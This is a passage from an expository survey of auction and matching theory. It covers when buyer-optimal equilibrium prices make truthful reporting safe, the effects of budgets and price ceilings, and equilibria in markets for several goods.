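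(buyers' total gain at the lowest prices − buyers' total gain at the highest prices) ÷ total value of the best assignment.

In the three-buyer market this is (9 − 0) ÷ 17, or about 53%.

Their model is a labour market with n agents, K types of workers and Q types of firms. The value of a match has a fixed part, which depends on the two types, and two random parts. One random part reflects how well the worker suits firms of that firm's type, and the other reflects how well the firm suits workers of that worker's type. As the market grows, the numbers of types stay fixed and each type's share of the agents never falls below a certain minimum.

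Under mild conditions on the random parts, the expected gap is then at most of order n^(−1/max(K, Q)), ignoring logarithmic factors. With two types on each side, this bound is about a tenth as large in a market 100 times as large. The result also requires that no set of worker types contains exactly as many workers as any set of firm types contains firms. If the random parts can take any value, the bound improves to about 1/n, and the market no longer needs to be unbalanced.

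The balance between buyers and sellers matters because one extra trader can change who has the bargaining power. *An Approximate Law of One Price in Random Assignment Games* (Romm and Hassidim, 2014) illustrates this with ten farmers who each have a bushel of wheat to sell. If there are nine buyers, each willing to pay 100 dollars for one bushel, the price is 0. With a tenth buyer, the price can be anything from 0 to 100 dollars.

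Romm and Hassidim find the same pattern when each worker-firm pair has its own random productivity, provided the random part is bounded. With equal numbers of workers and firms, the two sides can divide the surplus from good matches in very different ways, however large the market is. With just one extra worker, the set of equilibria shrinks almost to a point, and the workers' share of that surplus falls towards zero. They regard exact balance as a special case that real markets are unlikely to meet. Kanoria and colleagues also find a gap that never vanishes in a simple balanced version of their model, but their simulations show small gaps in a wide range of other markets, including fairly small ones.

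These studies measure the scope for lying when everyone else is honest. Other researchers study what happens when all traders lie to the extent that it is profitable. In *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994) study a double auction with m buyers and m sellers, in which the auctioneer sets a price that balances reported demand and supply. The traders do not know each other's values, and each chooses the report that is best on average given how the others behave.

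In any such equilibrium, traders misreport their values by at most an amount of order 1/m, and the resulting inefficiency is of order 1/m². Having ten times as many traders therefore reduces the bound on misreporting to a tenth and the bound on inefficiency to a hundredth. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989) had already found the same 1/m limit on misreporting in *The rate of convergence to efficiency in the buyer's bid double auction*.

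The working-paper version of *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* compares this with a mechanism that fixes the price in advance, whose inefficiency falls only as 1/√m. So in a large market, a rule that leaves a small incentive to lie can be much more efficient than one that removes the incentive by ignoring supply and demand.

The reply from large markets is convincing for individual sellers but much weaker against bribes and favours. Suppose that ten farmers each sell a bushel of wheat and eleven buyers are each willing to pay 100 dollars for one. The only equilibrium price is 100, so the gap is zero and no buyer gains anything. If one buyer pretends not to want any wheat, the lowest equilibrium price falls to 0. The other ten buyers then gain 100 dollars each, and the one who lied loses nothing. The same would happen with a million farmers and a million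 and one buyers. Prices can therefore move a long way when a losing buyer withdraws, even if a small gap limits what sellers can gain by lying.

### Truth that is hard to recognise

Buyers who cannot gain by lying may not realise it. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) proposes a stricter standard for mechanisms that people can recognise as safe. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where a person could first depart from it, the worst outcome from following it is at least as good as the best outcome from departing. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if everyone has such a strategy.

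The sealed-bid second-price auction fails this test. Suppose a buyer values an item at 10. At worst, an honest bid loses and gains nothing, while at best, a bid of 9 wins at a price of 0 and gains 10. These outcomes occur against different rival bids, and an honest bid would also have gained 10 in the case where the bid of 9 did. But to notice this, a buyer has to compare the two bids separately for each possible set of rival bids.

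In an English auction, the buyer only has to decide whether to stay in as the price rises. While the price is below 10, leaving gives 0, and staying until 10 can never give less. Above 10, staying can only give a loss or 0. An honest bidder would get the same result in both auctions, but in the English auction the right choice is obvious at every step.

With two items, answering honestly in the ascending auction is no longer obviously dominant, because the worst outcome from honesty is worse than the best outcome from misreporting. When both prices are 0, buyer 1 prefers A, but in the worst case after asking for it, rivals drive up both prices until buyer 1 gains nothing. If buyer 1 asks for B instead, the best case is to get it at a price of 0 and gain 6.

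Any auction that avoids this problem risks a large loss of total value. In *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Ron (2023) considers markets with m items and n unit-demand bidders, where m and n are both at least two. Ron proves that an obviously strategy-proof mechanism cannot guarantee more than a fraction 1/min(m, n) of the highest possible total value if it uses no randomness, never pays bidders, and never leaves an honest bidder with a loss.

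Ron considers the first moment when some bidder's answer depends on their valuation. Suppose this bidder values item 1 very highly. If they answer honestly, a rival may turn out to value it just as highly, so that the bidder either loses it or pays a high price. If they answer as though item 1 were worth only 1 to them, the rival may turn out to want item 2, and the bidder gets item 1 for at most 1. The best outcome of lying is therefore better than the worst outcome of honesty, so in an obviously strategy-proof mechanism both valuations must lead to the same answer. Ron links further valuations in the same way until all of them require the same answer, which contradicts the assumption that the answer depends on the valuation.

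Selling all the items as one bundle in an English auction is very crude, but it achieves the best possible guarantee. In the three-buyer market, buyer 1 would win the bundle at a price of 8, keep A and have no use for B. The total value would be 10 instead of 17.

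## Is any other mechanism as good for single-item buyers?

Miyake proved in 1998 that among mechanisms that always select an equilibrium, only the buyer-optimal one is strategy-proof for buyers. But an auctioneer could use a mechanism that doesn't always select an equilibrium, for example by charging an entry fee, holding items back or favouring one buyer, and some of these mechanisms are also strategy-proof for buyers. Economists have therefore listed other conditions a good mechanism should meet. For several of these lists, only the buyer-optimal mechanism meets every condition.

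Unless stated otherwise, a single auctioneer owns all the items and has no use for them, so reservation prices are 0.

### When wealth does not matter

An outcome is efficient if no other outcome makes one buyer better off without hurting another buyer or reducing the auctioneer's revenue. Revenue has to count because otherwise the auctioneer could always improve an outcome by giving buyers money. With quasi-linear utility, an efficient rule maximises the total value of the assignment, whatever buyers pay.

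Holmström showed in 1979 that the Groves rules are then the only efficient and strategy-proof rules, as Morimoto and Serizawa (2015) recount in *Strategy-proofness and efficiency with non-quasi-linear preferences*. A Groves rule charges each buyer an amount that does not depend on their own report, minus the total value that the other buyers get. In the VCG rule, the first amount is the highest total value the other buyers could get if that buyer were absent.

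Buyer 1 in the three-buyer market shows why the auctioneer has so little freedom. Like the VCG mechanism, any strategy-proof rule offers buyer 1 a list of prices that their own report cannot change. Let a and b be the values that buyer 1 reports for A and B. The best total value is a + 7 if buyer 1 gets A, b + 8 if buyer 1 gets B, and 12 if buyer 1 gets nothing. An efficient rule therefore ranks giving buyer 1 A above giving them nothing exactly when a is above 5, and above giving them B exactly when a − b is above 1. If A cost only 4 more than getting nothing, a buyer who valued A at 4.50 would exaggerate to get it. So A must cost exactly 5 more than nothing and, by the same reasoning, exactly 1 more than B. The list must be buyer 1's VCG prices plus an amount e that is the same whatever buyer 1 gets.

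This amount, e, works like an entry fee, or like a reward if it is negative. Two further conditions can rule it out. Individual rationality means that no buyer ends up worse off than with no item and no payment. No subsidy for losers means that a buyer without an item never receives money. Together they imply that a buyer without an item pays exactly 0. If there are more buyers than items, any buyer would get no item by reporting low enough values, and e doesn't depend on the buyer's own report, so e is always 0. Each buyer then pays only the VCG payment, which for single-item buyers is the lowest equilibrium price.

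### When wealth matters

Wakabayashi, Sakai and Serizawa (2025) note in *A general characterization of the minimum price Walrasian rule with reserve prices* that Britain sold five licences for mobile phone frequencies in 2000 for 22.5 billion pounds, about 2.5% of its GDP. A bidder who pays that much may have too little left for equipment, or may have to borrow at rising interest rates, so quasi-linear utility is a poor assumption here.

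The obvious adaptation of the VCG mechanism, which treats the most that each buyer would pay for an item as its value, can reward misreporting and give an inefficient outcome. In an example from Morimoto and Serizawa, buyer Y values A at 3 and B at 5, buyer Z values A at 6 and B at 2, and both have quasi-linear utility. Buyer X would pay up to 9 for A and up to 10 for B, but would rather have A at 6 than B at 5. If all three report truthfully, the adapted rule sells B to X for 5 and A to Z for 4. If X instead claims quasi-linear values of 8 for A and 5 for B, X gets A for 6, which X prefers. The truthful outcome is also inefficient. If X paid 6 for A, Y paid 5 for B and Z received 2, X would be better off, Y and Z would be as well off as before, and the auctioneer would still collect 9.

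The buyer-optimal mechanism avoids both problems, and Morimoto and Serizawa proved that no other mechanism does under reasonable conditions. They assume that there are more buyers than items, that each buyer gets at most one, and that buyers may have any "classical" preferences. These preferences are continuous, and a buyer who has them prefers to pay less, prefers any item to none at the same payment, and would accept some finite amount of money to make up for any change of item. Under these assumptions, a rule is strategy-proof, efficient, individually rational and free of subsidies for losers if and only if it always selects an equilibrium with the lowest prices.

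No condition is redundant, because for each one there is a rule that violates it and meets the other three.

| Condition | A rule that violates only this condition |
|---|---|
| Strategy-proofness | Select the highest equilibrium prices |
| Efficiency | Sell nothing and charge nobody |
| Individual rationality | Charge every buyer a fixed entry fee, then use the lowest equilibrium prices |
| No subsidy for losers | Pay every buyer a fixed reward, then use the lowest equilibrium prices |

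With quasi-linear utility, the entry fee could also depend on the other buyers' reports. With wealth effects, such a fee can give those buyers a reason to misreport. Suppose one item is for sale, and buyer 2 has to pay a fee equal to buyer 1's reported value. Buyer 1 values the item at 4. If buyer 1 reports 4, buyer 2 pays a fee of 4 and would then pay up to 2 for the item, so buyer 1 wins at a price of 2. If buyer 1 reports 7, the higher fee leaves buyer 2 poorer and willing to pay only 1 for the item, so buyer 1 wins at a price of 1. Morimoto and Serizawa left open whether efficiency and strategy-proofness alone permit anything other than the lowest equilibrium prices with fixed fees.

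Because the buyer-optimal mechanism is also group strategy-proof, asking for that stronger property from the start would single out the same rule.

### Why no other price will do

The proof shows that a rule meeting the four conditions can charge neither more nor less than the lowest equilibrium prices. With one item, this takes two steps:

- Suppose the winner pays more than the second-highest value. They could claim a value just above the second-highest instead. They would still get the item, by efficiency, and would pay no more than they claimed, by individual rationality.
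- Suppose the winner pays some amount t below the second-highest value. Then consider a buyer facing the same rivals whose true value lies between t and the second-highest value. If honest, this buyer gets nothing. By copying the winner's report, they would get the item for t.

Wakabayashi and colleagues explain how to rule out overcharging when there are several items. Suppose buyer 1 gets A in the buyer-optimal equilibrium but is worse off under the rule. Buyer 1 could then claim to value A at slightly more than its lowest equilibrium price and everything else at almost nothing. The rule cannot now give A to buyer 1, who would pay little more than the equilibrium price and so gain from lying. By efficiency, another buyer must get A, and must pay more than its lowest equilibrium price. That buyer is also worse off than in the buyer-optimal equilibrium, where they could have had A for less.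 If they change their report in the same way, yet another buyer ends up worse off, and this continues until everyone has changed their report. The last buyer must then pay more for an item than they claimed it was worth to them, which individual rationality forbids.

Morimoto and Serizawa rule out undercharging by starting from an imaginary market in which every buyer is indifferent between getting nothing and getting any item at its lowest equilibrium price. In the three-buyer market, this makes everybody value A at 5 and B at 3, and the same reasoning as for a single item shows that no winner can pay less. The proof then restores the true preferences one buyer at a time. If buyer 1 paid less than 5 for A after this change, they could have gained in the imaginary market by reporting their true preferences. Most of the rest of the proof shows that the buyers whose preferences are still imaginary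 cannot pay less either.

### More items than buyers

Morimoto and Serizawa could not say whether their theorem holds when there are at least as many items as buyers. This case matters in practice because one large competitor can keep small bidders out of an auction. Sakai and Serizawa (2021) extended the theorem to any number of buyers and items, and Wakabayashi and colleagues also allowed the auctioneer to value the items.

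Both extensions require that no buyer receives money, whether they win or lose. If every buyer is sure to get an item, a condition on losers has no effect, and the auctioneer could pay each buyer a dollar without violating any of the original four conditions.

When the auctioneer values the items, efficiency must include the value the auctioneer gives up by selling. The only rule that meets the conditions then uses the lowest equilibrium prices, with reservation prices equal to the auctioneer's true values. A higher reservation price would not give any buyer a reason to lie, but it would sometimes prevent a sale that would benefit both sides. The theorem also covers items that belong to different sellers, provided the sellers' values are common knowledge and their utility is quasi-linear.

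### The most revenue from the lowest prices

No equilibrium raises less money than the one with the lowest prices. Yet Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa (2020), in *Strategy-proof multi-object mechanism design*, proved that no rule in a broad class raises more, whatever the buyers' preferences happen to be. The rules in this class are strategy-proof and individually rational, never pay buyers, and meet two further conditions:

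- *equal treatment of equals*: buyers with identical preferences end up equally well off;
- *no wastage*: every item goes to some buyer.

The result does not assume efficiency. It holds for quasi-linear utility, for all classical preferences, and for some narrower domains with wealth effects.

Every rule in the class leaves each buyer at least as well off as the buyer-optimal equilibrium does, so no buyer pays more for an item than its lowest equilibrium price, and total revenue cannot exceed the sum of those prices. The buyer-optimal mechanism is therefore the worst for buyers in this class, although it is the best for them among mechanisms that select an equilibrium.

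An auctioneer who wants more money has to give up one of the conditions. In the three-buyer market, the lowest equilibrium prices raise 8. Reserve prices of 9 for A and 5 for B would raise 14, but would leave items unsold if the buyers valued them less. Myerson showed in 1981 that a suitable reserve price maximises average revenue when one item is for sale and the bidders are alike. *Equity in auction design with unit-demand agents and non-quasilinear preferences* defends the no-wastage condition by arguing that governments often abandon reserve prices and resell the unsold licences.

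Favouring one buyer can also raise more revenue. If two buyers value an item at 10 and 2, the auctioneer could offer it to the first for 7 and, if the first declines, give it to the second for free. Neither buyer has a reason to lie, and the auctioneer gets 7 instead of 2. But if both valued the item at 8, the first would gain 1 and the second nothing, which violates equal treatment.

Sakai and Serizawa extended the revenue result to any number of items in *Strategy-proof mechanism design with non-quasi-linear preferences* (2023). When there are more items than buyers, some items must stay unsold, so they require only that no buyer would rather have an unsold item for free.

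### Fairness instead of efficiency

A stricter standard of fairness is no-envy, which means that no buyer would rather have another buyer's item at the price that buyer pays. If every item is allocated, this almost amounts to competitive equilibrium, because each winner's payment can serve as the item's price. Svensson characterised the envy-free and strategy-proof rules in 2004 and, in work on coalitions, in 2009. Those results need no condition on losers, only a lower limit on the buyers' total payments. The buyer-optimal mechanism is the only one of these rules that is also individually rational, pays nobody and allocates every item. So any envy-free rule that meets these three conditions and is strategy-proof is also group strategy-proof.

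Tierney (2022) found a connection in the opposite direction for agents who may receive packages of items and have a restricted form of quasi-linear utility. A rule must be envy-free if it prevents pairs from profiting by lying together, ignores people's names, and never lets a small change in preferences cause a jump in welfare.

Equal treatment of equals is much weaker than no-envy, since it applies only when two buyers have exactly the same preferences. *Equity in auction design with unit-demand agents and non-quasilinear preferences* (February 2026) nevertheless proves that the buyer-optimal mechanism is the only rule in the paper's class that satisfies it when there are more buyers than items, there are at least two different items, and all classical preferences are allowed. Under these conditions, equal treatment of equals and no wastage therefore guarantee efficiency within that class.

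Suppose three buyers would each pay up to 10 for either A or B, and buyer 1 gets A for less than 10.

1. Change the preferences of buyers 1 and 2 so that buyer 1 still gets A for less than 10 and buyer 2 gets B. Choose buyer 2's new preferences so that they would not swap B at its current price even for a free A, but would pay more than 10 for A if they had nothing.
2. Now give buyer 1 the same preferences as buyer 3. Buyer 1 could still get A cheaply by lying, so an honest report must also leave them strictly better off than with nothing.
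3. By equal treatment, buyer 3 must be strictly better off too. They take both items, and buyer 2 gets nothing.
4. The lowest equilibrium price of A is still 10, so buyer 2 would gain in the buyer-optimal equilibrium. This contradicts the fact that every rule in the class treats each buyer at least that well.

Buyer 2's preferences in step 1 require wealth effects, and the theorem fails for quasi-linear utility. It also fails when items are identical, or when buyers' preferences always make the items normal goods, which people want more as they grow richer. The revenue result still holds for quasi-linear utility, but the class then includes other rules. The full proof has eleven steps, and the three economists admit they have no intuition for the result.

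The buyer-optimal mechanism does not satisfy every notion of fairness. Kurashita and Sakai (2026), in *Egalitarian-equivalent and strategy-proof mechanisms in homogeneous multi-object allocation problems*, study egalitarian-equivalence when the items are identical and there are more buyers than items. Egalitarian-equivalence requires a single reference bundle, such as "an item for 8 dollars", that every buyer finds as good as what they get. In the second-price auction with values of 10, 8 and 5, buyer 1 gets the item for 8. Buyer 2 is indifferent between that bundle and nothing, but buyer 3 would rather have nothing, so the auction is not egalitarian-equivalent.

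If a rule must also be strategy-proof, individually rational and free of subsidies, it can sell items only when all the buyers who would lose an ordinary auction have the same value. Here it would have to leave the item unsold. The conflict with efficiency disappears only if there is exactly one fewer item than buyers, because then only one buyer loses.

Kurashita and Sakai also replace strategy-proofness with non-obvious manipulability, which rules out only lies whose best case is better than honesty's best case or whose worst case is better than honesty's worst case. Efficient rules then exist, but they mostly make winners pay their full reported value. These rules satisfy the weaker condition because an honest buyer might get an item for free if all the potential losers reported a value of zero.

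## What happens when buyers have budgets or prices are capped?

The results for single-item buyers allow wealth to affect demand, but they assume that utility changes gradually with money and that some payment can offset any difference between two items. (Work on trading networks uses a related condition called bounded compensating variations.) A hard budget or a legal price ceiling violates these assumptions, so even a market with a single item may have no equilibrium.

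When buyers have budgets, there may be no price that clears the market. Suppose a seller with a reservation price of 0 offers one item to two buyers, who each value it at 10 but can pay at most 5. Both want the item at any price up to 5, and neither can buy it at a higher price, so it stays unsold even though its price is above the reservation price.

Without budgets, the price could rise to 10, where both buyers would be indifferent between buying the item and going without it. With budgets, each buyer gains at least 5 from buying at any price they can pay, and 0 from going without. No payment makes them indifferent, so the buyer who goes without the item always prefers the winner's outcome.

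### Soft limits

Now suppose that each buyer has 5 in cash and can borrow more, but must repay 2 for every 1 borrowed. At a price p above 5, the item gives a buyer a gain of

10 − 5 − 2(p − 5) = 15 − 2p,

which is 0 when p is 7.50. At that price both buyers are indifferent, and the market has an equilibrium again. If they had to repay 100 for every 1 borrowed, the equilibrium price would be 5.05. The equilibrium disappears only when borrowing becomes impossible.

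The guarantee of group strategy-proofness therefore covers buyers who borrow at a rising cost. Alaei and colleagues require only that a buyer's utility from an item falls continuously as the payment rises, and that some finite payment makes the item not worth buying. A buyer who cannot borrow more than a fixed sum does not meet the continuity requirement if the house is worth more to them than they can pay.

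### Two repairs for hard budgets

Aggarwal, Muthukrishnan and colleagues (2008), in *General Auction Mechanism for Search Advertising*, let each buyer report a value and a maximum price for each item, and replace equilibrium with a weaker notion of stability. Leaving reservation prices aside, suppose buyer i currently gains bᵢ, values item j at vᵢⱼ and can pay at most mᵢⱼ for it. If the item's price is pⱼ, the outcome is stable when every such pair satisfies

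bᵢ ≥ vᵢⱼ − pⱼ or pⱼ ≥ mᵢⱼ.

A stable outcome can leave a buyer wanting an item at its current price, as long as they cannot pay more for it. If two buyers want the same item and each can pay at most 5, there are two stable outcomes. In each, one buyer gets the item for 5 and the other cannot outbid them. Each buyer prefers the outcome in which they win, so neither outcome is buyer-optimal.

If two buyers have maximum prices of 5 and 6 for an item, the buyer-optimal outcome gives it to the buyer with the maximum of 6, at a price of 5. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that a buyer-optimal stable outcome exists whenever the market is in "general position", a condition that rules out certain ties. Under this condition, no group of buyers can all gain by misreporting their values or maximum prices. They still look for an honest buyer who would block the outcome, but they replace the continuity argument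 with induction on the steps of a modified Hungarian method.

*Sponsored Search, Market Equilibria, and the Hungarian Method* (Dütting, Henzinger and Weber, 2009) keeps the requirement that every buyer gets their favourite affordable option, but allows an item to stay unsold at a positive price. A buyer-optimal outcome then always exists. If both buyers in the example have a maximum of 5, the price is 5 and nobody gets the item, although each values it at 10.

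This version also requires buyers to pay strictly less than their maximum, because otherwise there may be no lowest equilibrium price. Suppose two buyers want one item, and their maximums are 5 and 6. If buyers may pay exactly their maximum, both want the item at 5, so the equilibrium prices are those above 5 and up to 6, a range with no lowest price. If they must pay less, the range includes 5 and excludes 6, so the lowest equilibrium price is 5.

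### Ties that make lying profitable

To see what general position means, imagine that one buyer's gain gradually falls as prices rise, and that other prices adjust to keep a chain of buyers indifferent. Along the way, a buyer in the chain may reach a maximum price, an item may reach its reservation price, or a buyer may prefer to buy nothing. A market is in general position if no two of these events coincide, whichever buyer we start from. In the example, both buyers reach their maximum prices when buyer 1's gain falls to 5, so the market is not in general position.

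Taken literally, the condition fails whenever two buyers face the same reservation price for an item. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest breaking ties with tiny changes to the numbers.

A fixed tie-breaking order determines who wins, but it does not always make honesty safe. Suppose both maximums are 5 and the auctioneer gives buyer 1 the item for 5. If buyer 2 claims a maximum of 6, buyer 2 wins instead, still pays only 5, and gains 5 from the lie. This particular lie fails if buyers must pay less than their maximum, because buyer 2 could not then pay 5. But a more complicated tie can make lying profitable even then. Dütting and colleagues give an example with three items and three buyers, all with different budgets:

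| | Item A | Item B | Item C | Must pay less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer X | 6 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Buyer Y | 11 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Buyer Z | 0 | 10 | 4 | 3 |

In an ascending auction, the prices of A and B soon rise together, with A costing 1 more than B. When A reaches 4, Y can no longer buy it. At the same moment, B reaches 3 and Z can no longer buy it. If only one of them had dropped out, the competition would have ended there. Instead, both turn to C and bid up its price to 2. The outcome depends on this coincidence, as small changes to Z's budget show.

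| Z must pay less than | Prices of A, B and C | Y gets | Y's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.90 | 3.90, 2.90 and 0 | A | 7.10 |
| 3 | 4, 3 and 2 | B | 2 |
| 3.10 | 4, 3 and 0 | C | 4 |

When Z's limit is exactly 3, Y can claim that A is worthless, get C for free, and gain 4 instead of 2. Honest reports lead to an equilibrium with the lowest possible prices, yet a buyer acting alone can still gain by lying.

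The first step of the earlier proof for groups fails here. That step would imply that at least one of the three items is free, but all of them cost more than 0. The prices of A and B cannot fall even slightly, because Y would want A again and Z would want B again.

An equilibrium may not exist even when buyers' budgets all differ. Ashlagi, Braverman and Hassidim (2009), in *Ascending Unit Demand Auctions with Budget Limits*, give an example with two items and three buyers, whose budgets are 10, 11 and 1,000. The first buyer wants only item 1 and the second wants only item 2, and each values that item at far more than their budget. The third values the items at 20 and 21. The prices rise to 10 and 11, where the first two buyers drop out, and the third takes one item and leaves the other unsold at a positive price.

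The coincidence here is 20 + 11 = 21 + 10. If no two different sets of values and budgets have the same sum, an equilibrium with the lowest prices exists and no single buyer can gain by lying. Ashlagi and colleagues also prove that any strategy-proof auction that always selects an equilibrium must select this one.

Later papers weaken the conditions. *An expressive mechanism for auctions on the web* (Dütting, Henzinger and Weber, 2015) allows utility to jump at several prices, and uses a less restrictive condition on ties than Aggarwal and colleagues do. *Truthful unit-demand auctions with budgets revisited* (Henzinger and Loitzenbauer, 2015) identifies exactly when honesty is optimal in buyer-optimal mechanisms. It also constructs a randomised mechanism that works for any values and budgets. Under this mechanism, no buyer can raise their average gain by lying, and every buyer does at least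 as well as in the buyer-optimal outcome.

### Budgets in position auctions

Different budgets are enough in position auctions, where advertisers compete for slots on a search page. A slot's value to an advertiser is the number of clicks it brings times the advertiser's value per click, so all advertisers agree on which slots are better. In *Position Auctions with Budgets*, Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues give an example in which slot 1 brings 1.1 times as many clicks as slot 2.

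| | Value of slot 1 | Value of slot 2 | Must pay less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser 1 | 22 | 20 | 7.50 |
| Advertiser 2 | 11 | 10 | 7.60 |
| Advertiser 3 | 7.70 | 7 | 100 |

Advertiser 3 gets the better slot for 7.60 and advertiser 2 gets the other for 7.50. Advertiser 1, who values both slots most, gets nothing. The total value is 17.70, compared with 32 for the best assignment without budgets. The outcome is still Pareto-optimal, given what the advertisers can afford.

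An English auction with a single rising price does not work here. When the price reaches 7, advertiser 3 must decide whether to drop out, because slot 2 is worth no more than 7 to them. If they leave, they lose the chance to get slot 1 for 7.60. Ashlagi and colleagues therefore use a separate price for each slot, and let advertisers who drop out of the bidding for one slot return for a better one.

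Their mechanism cancels the auction if two advertisers report the same budget, which slightly weakens the guarantee. An advertiser should be honest if the others are honest. But if a rival falsely reports a budget equal to the advertiser's true one, the advertiser can do better by reporting a slightly different budget.

Ashlagi and colleagues also point out that such positive results depend on each buyer wanting only one item. Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan proved in 2008 that when buyers with private budgets want several items, no auction is both strategy-proof and Pareto-optimal, even with two buyers and two identical items.

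### Price ceilings

A legal price ceiling sets the same limit on an item's price for every buyer. Ties, which arise only by coincidence when buyers have budgets, therefore become normal, and something other than price has to determine who gets the item.

Andersson and Svensson (2012), in *Non-Manipulable House Allocation with Rent Control*, use a fixed priority order, such as a waiting list. They define an equilibrium with rationing by the following conditions:

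- every price lies between the reservation price and the ceiling, and an unsold house costs its reservation price;
- no buyer prefers an unsold house to what they get;
- a buyer may prefer another buyer's house only if it costs its ceiling price and the other buyer has higher priority;
- no exchange of houses could help one buyer without hurting another or violating the priority order.

The last condition matters when buyers are indifferent. If buyer 1 has priority and likes houses A and B equally, giving buyer 1 house A respects the priority order. But if buyer 2 has B and prefers A, they could swap without any loss to buyer 1. The published article, Andersson and Svensson (2014), uses the name "rationing price equilibrium".

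The mechanism selects the rationing equilibrium with the lowest prices. In the three-buyer market without a cap, the lowest equilibrium prices are 5 for A and 3 for B. If the law caps the price of A at 3 and leaves B uncapped, the outcome depends on which buyer has the highest priority.

| Highest priority | A goes to | B goes to | Prices of A and B | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | Buyer 1 | Buyer 2 | 3 and 3 | 17 |
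| Buyer 2 | Buyer 2 | Buyer 1 | 3 and 3 | 14 |
| Buyer 3 | Buyer 3 | Buyer 2 | 3 and 6 | 12 |

If buyer 3 has the highest priority, buyer 1 cannot get A at any price and has to compete with buyer 2 for B. The cap on A then doubles the price of B.

If the ceilings are too high to bind, the priority order has no effect and the mechanism selects the buyer-optimal equilibrium. If every ceiling equals the reservation price, prices are fixed and the mechanism becomes a serial dictatorship, in which buyers choose in order of priority. The model also covers minimum wages, with firms' highest acceptable wages in place of reservation prices.

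In the market with one item and two identical buyers, the buyer with priority gets the item under a price ceiling of 5. The same tie-breaking order failed with budgets because buyer 2 could claim to have more money. A buyer cannot gain this way under a legal ceiling, because no report can change the ceiling.

Another option is to exclude some buyers from particular houses during the auction. Talman and Yang proposed an auction of this kind in 2008, and Andersson, Yang and Zhang (2014) prove in *How to Efficiently Allocate Houses under Price Controls* that it always reaches a core allocation in finitely many steps. Andersson and Svensson say it is unclear whether buyers can manipulate this auction.

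### What "almost all profiles" means

Andersson and Svensson prove that their mechanism is non-manipulable for "almost all" preference profiles, where a profile lists every buyer's preferences. The published version extends the result to groups of buyers. The theorem excludes profiles in which a chain of indifferent buyers can connect two houses whose prices are both at a legal or reservation limit. Buying nothing counts as a house with a fixed price of 0. If preferences vary continuously and are drawn at random, such profiles have probability zero.

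The 2012 version left open whether anyone could gain by lying at the excluded profiles. *Non-Manipulable House Allocation with Rent Control Revisited* (2015) proves that someone can gain at one or more of them, so the exception is necessary.

Such coincidences may be more common in practice than their zero probability suggests, because people often think in round numbers. If the ceiling on A in the three-buyer market were 4 instead of 3, buyer 1 would gain 6 from A at its ceiling and 6 from B at its reservation price of 0. The theorem would then not cover this market, though it might still be impossible for any buyer to gain by lying.

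## Do side-optimal equilibria exist when agents trade several goods?

When a buyer wants several goods as a package, a market may have no equilibrium. Suppose buyer X values items A and B together at 3 and either one alone at 0. Buyer Y wants one item and values either at 2. The two sellers have reservation prices of 0.

- If X gets both items, Y must be content with nothing, so each item costs at least 2. X would then pay at least 4 for a package worth 3.
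- If Y gets one item, nobody has a use for the other, so its price is 0. Y's own item must then be free too, or Y would switch. But if both items are free, X wants both.
- If nobody buys anything, both items are free, and both buyers want them.

With single-item buyers, prices could always match demand to supply, but here they cannot. When each item costs 1.50, X is equally happy with both items or neither, and Y wants one, so total demand is either three items or one, but never the two available.

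Even when an equilibrium exists, there may be none that is best for every seller if buyers value goods as a package. Suppose X is the only buyer and values A and B together at 11. Any two prices that add up to at most 11 are equilibrium prices. The seller of A would like 11 for A and 0 for B, and the seller of B would like the opposite.

### When goods are substitutes

Both problems disappear if buyers have quasi-linear utility and their preferences satisfy gross substitutes, which means that a buyer who demands a good still demands it when only the prices of other goods rise. Single-item buyers always meet this condition. Buyer X violates it, because X buys both A and B when each is priced at 1, but drops both if the price of B rises to 2.50 and the price of A stays the same.

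Kelso and Crawford proved in 1982 that gross substitutes guarantee an equilibrium in a labour market where firms hire several workers and each worker takes one job. Their argument extends the salary adjustment process of Crawford and Knoer:

1. Salaries move in small steps. Each firm makes offers to its favourite group of workers at the lowest salaries.
2. A worker with several offers holds the best one and rejects the rest. A firm that still wants a worker who has rejected it must offer that worker one step more. It then chooses its favourite group again at the new salaries.
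3. Under gross substitutes, a firm never wants to withdraw an offer that a worker is holding just because other workers have become more expensive. Workers therefore never lose an offer they hold, salaries only rise, and the process ends.
4. The result is an equilibrium up to the size of the steps. As the steps shrink, the outcomes approach an exact equilibrium.

Schlegel points out that this proof does not need quasi-linear utility. It works whenever preferences are continuous in money, more money is always better, and enough money can make up for any difference between groups of workers.

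Gul and Stacchetti showed in 1999 that, with quasi-linear utility, if even one buyer violates gross substitutes, one can add single-item buyers so that no equilibrium exists. In the market with buyers X and Y, Y is the added buyer. Some markets with complements do have equilibria. Sun and Yang proved in 2006 that equilibria exist if the goods fall into two groups, such as tables and chairs, and every buyer sees goods in the same group as substitutes and goods in different groups as complements. The market with X and Y has no equilibrium because X treats A and B as complements while Y treats them as substitutes.

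Gul and Stacchetti also proved that equilibrium prices form a lattice under gross substitutes. A short argument uses the sum that fell with every step of the ascending auction. Let Vᵢ(p) be the largest gain that buyer i can get at prices p, and let

L(p) = Σᵢ Vᵢ(p) + Σⱼ pⱼ.

If the market has an equilibrium, the equilibrium prices are exactly those that minimise L. With quasi-linear utility, gross substitutes are equivalent to a property of the functions Vᵢ called submodularity, which implies that

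L(max of p and p′) + L(min of p and p′) ≤ L(p) + L(p′),

where the maximum and minimum are item by item. If p and p′ both minimise L, neither term on the left can be smaller than the minimum, so both must equal it. The item-by-item maximum and minimum are therefore equilibrium prices too. So buyers who want several goods still agree that the lowest equilibrium prices are best, and sellers agree on the highest.

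### Firms that both buy and sell

Many traders both buy and sell. Hatfield, Kominers and colleagues (2013), in *Stability and Competitive Equilibrium in Trading Networks*, give the example of the American used-car market. Franchised dealers sold 15.6 million used cars in 2011, 6.9 million of them to other dealers. A BMW dealer who accepts a Lexus in part exchange may do better to sell it to a Lexus dealer, who can refurbish it and offer a warranty.

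A trading network consists of firms and possible trades. Each trade has one buyer, one seller and its own price, so a seller may charge different buyers different prices. Some combinations of trades may be impossible for a firm; for example, a baker cannot sell bread without buying flour. In equilibrium, every firm carries out a set of trades that it likes best at the given prices, so the buyer and seller of each trade agree on whether it takes place.

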